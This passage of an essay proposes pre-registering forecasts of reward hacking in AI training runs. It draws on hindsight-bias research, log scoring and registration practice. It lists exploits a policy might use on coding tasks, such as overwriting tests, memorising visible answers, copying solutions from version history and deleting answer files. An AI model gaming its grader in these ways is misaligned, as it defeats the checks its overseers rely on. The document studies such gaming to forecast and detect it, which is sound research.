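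Klein wrote in 2007 that prospective hindsight makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The 1989 experiments don't support a claim that strong, because they examined the reasons people gave without checking whether those reasons were correct. A premortem may produce a longer list of exploits without including the one that occurs. It can also make the imagined exploits seem too likely, since people have just explained each one as if it had happened. The team should therefore use the premortem to collect exploits and estimate their probabilities later, when everyone can see the whole list.

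People also find it hard to judge how much a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that divide a failure into its possible causes. Participants saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems," to which participants assigned 7.8 percent of failures.

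Another group saw a tree that omitted the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three branches a combined 39.0 percent, so the share for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8 percent, but it rose only to 14.0 percent. Participants moved about a sixth of the missing share to that category and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Splitting a branch in two also increased the total share that people gave it, even though the causes were the same.

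Forecasters given a list of possible exploits will probably underestimate the chance that a policy finds one that isn't listed, and overestimate the chance of any exploit that the organizer has split into several entries.

A track record can help with the first error. Gordon recommends a method from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, now known as reference class forecasting, in which people start from how similar cases turned out and then adjust for the case at hand. Suppose gaming occurred in ten earlier runs, and in four of them the first exploit was not on the list. A forecaster who thinks there is an 80 percent chance of gaming would then start from 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent, as the chance that gaming occurs and the first exploit is unlisted. Hindsight can also influence which runs seem comparable, so the forecaster should choose them before training.

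### How to register a forecast for a training run

The procedure below combines these findings with the practice of Lyu and colleagues, who fixed a predicted winner and time window before each of their later runs.

1. The team freezes the environment, the grader, the starting policy and the training settings, and gives every forecaster the same files. Any change to them requires a new forecast.
2. Each forecaster privately writes down two or three exploits, with reasons. An organizer combines them into one list and adds two entries: "something unlisted" and "no gaming."
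3. Each forecaster divides 100 percent among the entries according to which will come true first.
4. The team writes a matching rule that determines what counts as each exploit, how common it must become, and how thoroughly someone will search for unlisted ones.
5. An independent registry timestamps the list, the probabilities and the rule before training begins.
6. After training, judges who don't know who predicted what decide which entry came true.
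7. The registry publishes every run, including those in which nothing happened.

The rule for deciding whether a behavior matches a prediction deserves the most work. Two strangers could agree on whether "the policy changes a test file, and the grader then accepts code that fails the original tests" came true, whereas "the policy cheats the tests" could describe almost anything. Lyu and colleagues wrote computer rules to recognize their 14 patterns and checked them against existing data. The rules matched all 6,123 labels in a collection of known hacks and raised no false alarms on 12,500 genuine solutions. A person who hadn't seen the verdicts of their hidden answer checker agreed with it on 195 of 200 responses.

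"No gaming" needs a definition as well, because a team that doesn't look for gaming won't find any. The rule could require someone to read 500 randomly chosen high-scoring responses from the end of training. If 1 percent of such responses contained an exploit, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, assuming the reader recognized every exploit. That is far from certain for subtle ones.

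People who made forecasts should not judge whether they came true. Louie, Rajan and Sibley (2007), in *Tackling the Monday-Morning Quarterback*, describe a field study in which people showed hindsight bias about a decision when its outcome agreed with their existing views, but not when it contradicted them. A forecaster who expected the policy to edit its tests may find it obvious that a borderline case counts as test editing. To avoid this, someone who has never seen the list of predictions could first describe what the policy did. Two judges would then separately compare that description with the predictions, without seeing the probabilities. This might have made it easier to settle the dispute over whether the research agents' early conclusions amounted to cherry-picking.

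### A worked example

Suppose a team is about to train a model on programming tasks and one forecaster registers the probabilities below. The last column gives the forecaster's penalty under the logarithmic score. If the event that happens had a registered probability of p, the penalty in bits is

log₂(1/p).

One bit corresponds to a factor of two in probability, so an event with a 50 percent chance counts as 1 bit and one with a 25 percent chance counts as 2.

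| What happens first | Registered probability | Penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| The policy overwrites the tests | 25% | 2.00 bits |
| It memorizes the answers to visible tests | 15% | 2.74 bits |
| It ends the program early | 10% | 3.32 bits |
| It copies the solution from the version history | 5% | 4.32 bits |
| It deletes the file of correct answers | 5% | 4.32 bits |
| It finds something unlisted | 20% | 2.32 bits |
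| No gaming | 20% | 2.32 bits |

The logarithmic score is useful because it measures how far a result should shift people's belief between two theories. If one theory assigned the event a probability of 30 percent and another assigned it 15 percent, the event favors the first theory by a factor of two, or 1 bit. Over several runs, the factors multiply and the bits add, provided each forecast takes account of the earlier results. Forecasters also can't expect to gain by exaggerating, because the expected penalty is lowest when they report their honest probabilities.

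Now suppose that the policy memorizes the visible answers. The forecaster gave this a 15 percent probability but remembers saying 50, and nobody checks. The penalty appears to be 1 bit instead of 2.74, which makes the forecast look 1.74 bits better. This overstates the support for the forecaster's theory by a factor of 50/15, or about 3.3. After ten such errors, the factor is (50/15)¹⁰, or about 170,000.

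Remembering 15 percent as 50 is an unusually large error. It multiplies the odds by 5.7, compared with an average of 1.96 in Fischhoff's first experiment. An error of average size would turn 15 percent into about 26, a difference of 0.78 bits. Ten such errors would still overstate the theory's support by a factor of about 220. Both calculations hold only if the person makes the same error every time, always in favor of the same theory.

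Even the smaller error is large compared with the evidence a single run provides about a forecaster's skill. Someone who knew nothing about the system might give each of the seven entries the same probability, for a penalty of 2.81 bits whatever happens. If the registered probabilities are exactly right, the forecaster's average penalty is 2.60 bits. The forecaster's knowledge therefore reduces the penalty by about 0.2 bits per run, and it would take about 16 runs on average to build up odds of 10 to 1 that this forecaster is better than the uninformed one. Misremembering one forecast by 1.74 bits changes the total penalty by more than that knowledge does over eight runs.

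### Adding a hindsight group

Registration records what people expected, but it doesn't measure how much they exaggerate the exploit's predictability once they know the result. To measure that, the team needs developers who haven't heard the result. After training, it would give every developer the frozen files and the list of entries, then tell a randomly chosen half what happened. The uninformed half would estimate the probabilities, and the informed half would give the estimates they think they would have made without knowing the result. The difference between the two groups' averages would be the exaggeration.

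The original forecasters can also take part, by recalling their probabilities before they see the record. Their recall may not agree with other measures of hindsight bias. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people's memories moved toward the outcome even though they came to rate it as less foreseeable. So a team that measures only one component of the bias can't assume it has measured the others.

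A study needs about 100 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, the average in the later meta-analysis. Few AI companies could find 200 suitable developers who hadn't heard about an interesting exploit. Several companies could pool their runs and have each participant judge some runs knowing the outcome and others without knowing it.

Old cases could supply more material if the organizers disguise them well. Gordon describes an exercise in which Israeli intelligence cadets estimate the likelihood of an attack from disguised versions of the reports available before the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Year after year, the cadets fail to predict the attack, although they have studied that war and the intelligence failure that preceded it. This evidence is anecdotal, since Gordon heard it from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps.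 AI researchers could still try something similar with little-known exploits, though the boat race is probably too famous to disguise.

### Patched loopholes

A developer who learns that the policy will probably overwrite its tests should protect the tests. The exploit then can't occur, so a good forecast looks like a false alarm. If the team instead leaves the tests unprotected to check the forecast, it may ruin an expensive training run.

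One solution is to train a smaller, cheaper model in a sealed copy of the original environment while the main run uses the patched one. Forecasters would register separate probabilities for the two runs. This makes it practical to freeze the environment, which developers of large systems can't easily do. The team behind Avalon-M1, for instance, made hundreds of fixes during training. However, a small model may not find an exploit that a larger one would, so the copy tests only the forecast for the small model. If an exploit could do real damage outside the test, leaving the loophole open may be unacceptable even in the copy.

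Forecasters can also predict what will happen if a particular loophole is closed, as Lyu and colleagues did when they blocked one pattern and predicted which pattern would win instead. Such a forecast can still be tested after the loophole is patched.

Social scientists have faced a similar problem when forecasts determine what gets tested. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) let researchers bet on whether published findings would hold up, then repeated the studies with the highest and lowest market prices. If they had repeated only those, traders would have had no reason to bet carefully on the studies in the middle. They therefore also repeated two of the remaining 17, chosen at random, and multiplied the payoffs for these by 8.5, the inverse of their 2 in 17 chance of being picked.

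An AI team could do the same with patches. If it can't keep an unpatched copy for every run, it could keep one for a random one in ten and count each result from those copies ten times when averaging scores. The average would then be fair to all the forecasts, though each of those results would affect it ten times as much.

### Long lists, empty lists and hidden forecasts

A forecaster who lists a hundred exploits is more likely to have named the one that occurs, but gains little from this under the logarithmic score. If the forecaster spreads 60 percent probability evenly over the hundred exploits, each gets 0.6 percent, and the penalty when one occurs is 7.4 bits. The long list looks impressive only to readers who count hits and ignore the probabilities.

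A more serious weakness is that the score can reward vague forecasts. A forecaster who names no exploits can put 80 percent on "something unlisted" and 20 percent on "no gaming." If any gaming occurs, their penalty is only 0.32 bits, far less than the 2.74 bits for someone who named the right exploit and gave it 15 percent. The organizer therefore has to combine everyone's suggestions into one list before anyone gives probabilities, so that all forecasters use the same entries and nobody can gain by being vague. The organizer can then use the private suggestions to measure separately who thought of the exploit and how often nobody did.

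A company may not want to publish a list of predicted exploits, because it could reveal the company's training environments or help people who want to abuse the system. An agent with internet access might also read the list during training. The usual solution is to keep the list private and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing a single character would change the code, so when the list is released, anyone can check that it hasn't been altered.

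A hash proves when someone wrote a forecast, but not that they wrote only one. Somebody could register ten lists that each give a different exploit a 90 percent chance, then reveal only the most accurate one. The registry should therefore allow each forecaster one entry per run and open all entries on a fixed date. Readers should treat an entry that its owner refuses to open as a failed forecast.

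Pre-registration mostly takes people's time, plus computing power for the sealed copies. A company could reduce both by registering only some runs, as long as it chooses them at random beforehand. If it chose afterwards, it would be tempted to pick the runs with the best stories and would end up with another list of striking exploits.

### AI forecasters that may know the answer

Language models can answer the same forecasting question hundreds of times at low cost. But a model that gives a high probability to circling in CoastRunners was almost certainly trained on accounts of the boat race, so its forecast is not evidence of foresight. Instructing it to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough. The students in Fischhoff's experiments could not reliably ignore outcomes they had been told, and there may be no record of what the model would have answered before it was trained on the outcome.

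Using a model whose training data ends before the event helps, but outcomes can leak in other ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) discusses several. If the model can search the web, limiting the search to older pages may not be enough, since someone may have updated a page after its listed date. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. For example, a test written in 2026 might include the question of whether a policy will game its grader by 2030. If the test includes only questions with known answers, the answer must be yes, because nobody could know before 2030 that it was no.

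The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. ForecastBench, a benchmark introduced in 2024, asks models about future events and scores their answers later. A registry of training runs would produce such questions regularly. The models would have to submit their probabilities before training, under the same rules as people, and would have no access to the team's internal messages once the run began.

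Researchers can give an AI forecaster the frozen files in one conversation and the same files plus the result in another, whereas a person who has learned the result can't unlearn it. If the model's training ended before the run, the first conversation is a foresight condition and the second a hindsight condition. The difference between the model's forecasts in the two conversations measures its hindsight bias, which would be worth knowing before using it as a judge. It would not show how biased human developers are.

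### What registration and markets have achieved elsewhere

Psychology has more experience with pre-registration than AI research does. Some psychology journals publish Registered Reports. Before anyone knows the results, reviewers assess the study's plan and the journal commits to publishing the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared these reports with ordinary psychology papers in 2021. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, which could explain part of the gap. But a 96 percent success rate is hard to believe, and it is more likely that many failed predictions went unpublished or were changed after the results came in.

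Publishing every registered run could change reports of gaming behaviors in a similar way, because readers would also see forecasts of exploits that never occurred and runs in which the policy simply did the task. Holzmeister and colleagues caution that evidence on the benefits of pre-registration is still limited and that researchers have also raised problems with it. For their own replications, they registered a plan for each study and later posted any deviations from it. AI teams could do the same, since training runs seldom go entirely to plan.

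Their market also shows that informed people can forecast research results. They gave 162 social scientists the equivalent of $50 each to bet on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. Of the 12 studies with the highest predicted chance of replicating, 10 replicated (83 percent), compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest (33 percent). Across all 26 studies that the team repeated, the average predicted chance was 58.5 percent, and 53.8 percent replicated.

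The correlation between prices and results was 0.51, with a p-value of 0.008. Most psychologists would call that statistically significant, but the team had preregistered a stricter threshold of 0.005, so it described the evidence as "suggestive." Without that threshold, it could have made a stronger claim from the same data.

A market on exploits would be harder to run than this one, where traders judged published findings with an agreed test of success for each. That is like choosing from a finished list of exploits. The market's success is therefore a reason to expect that developers could rank listed exploits fairly well, but it is not evidence that they could think of the right ones. Frequent results might help developers improve. Roese and Vohs argue that expertise protects against hindsight bias mainly in fields with clear and regular feedback, such as weather forecasting, and few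 AI developers currently get such feedback on their predictions of gaming.
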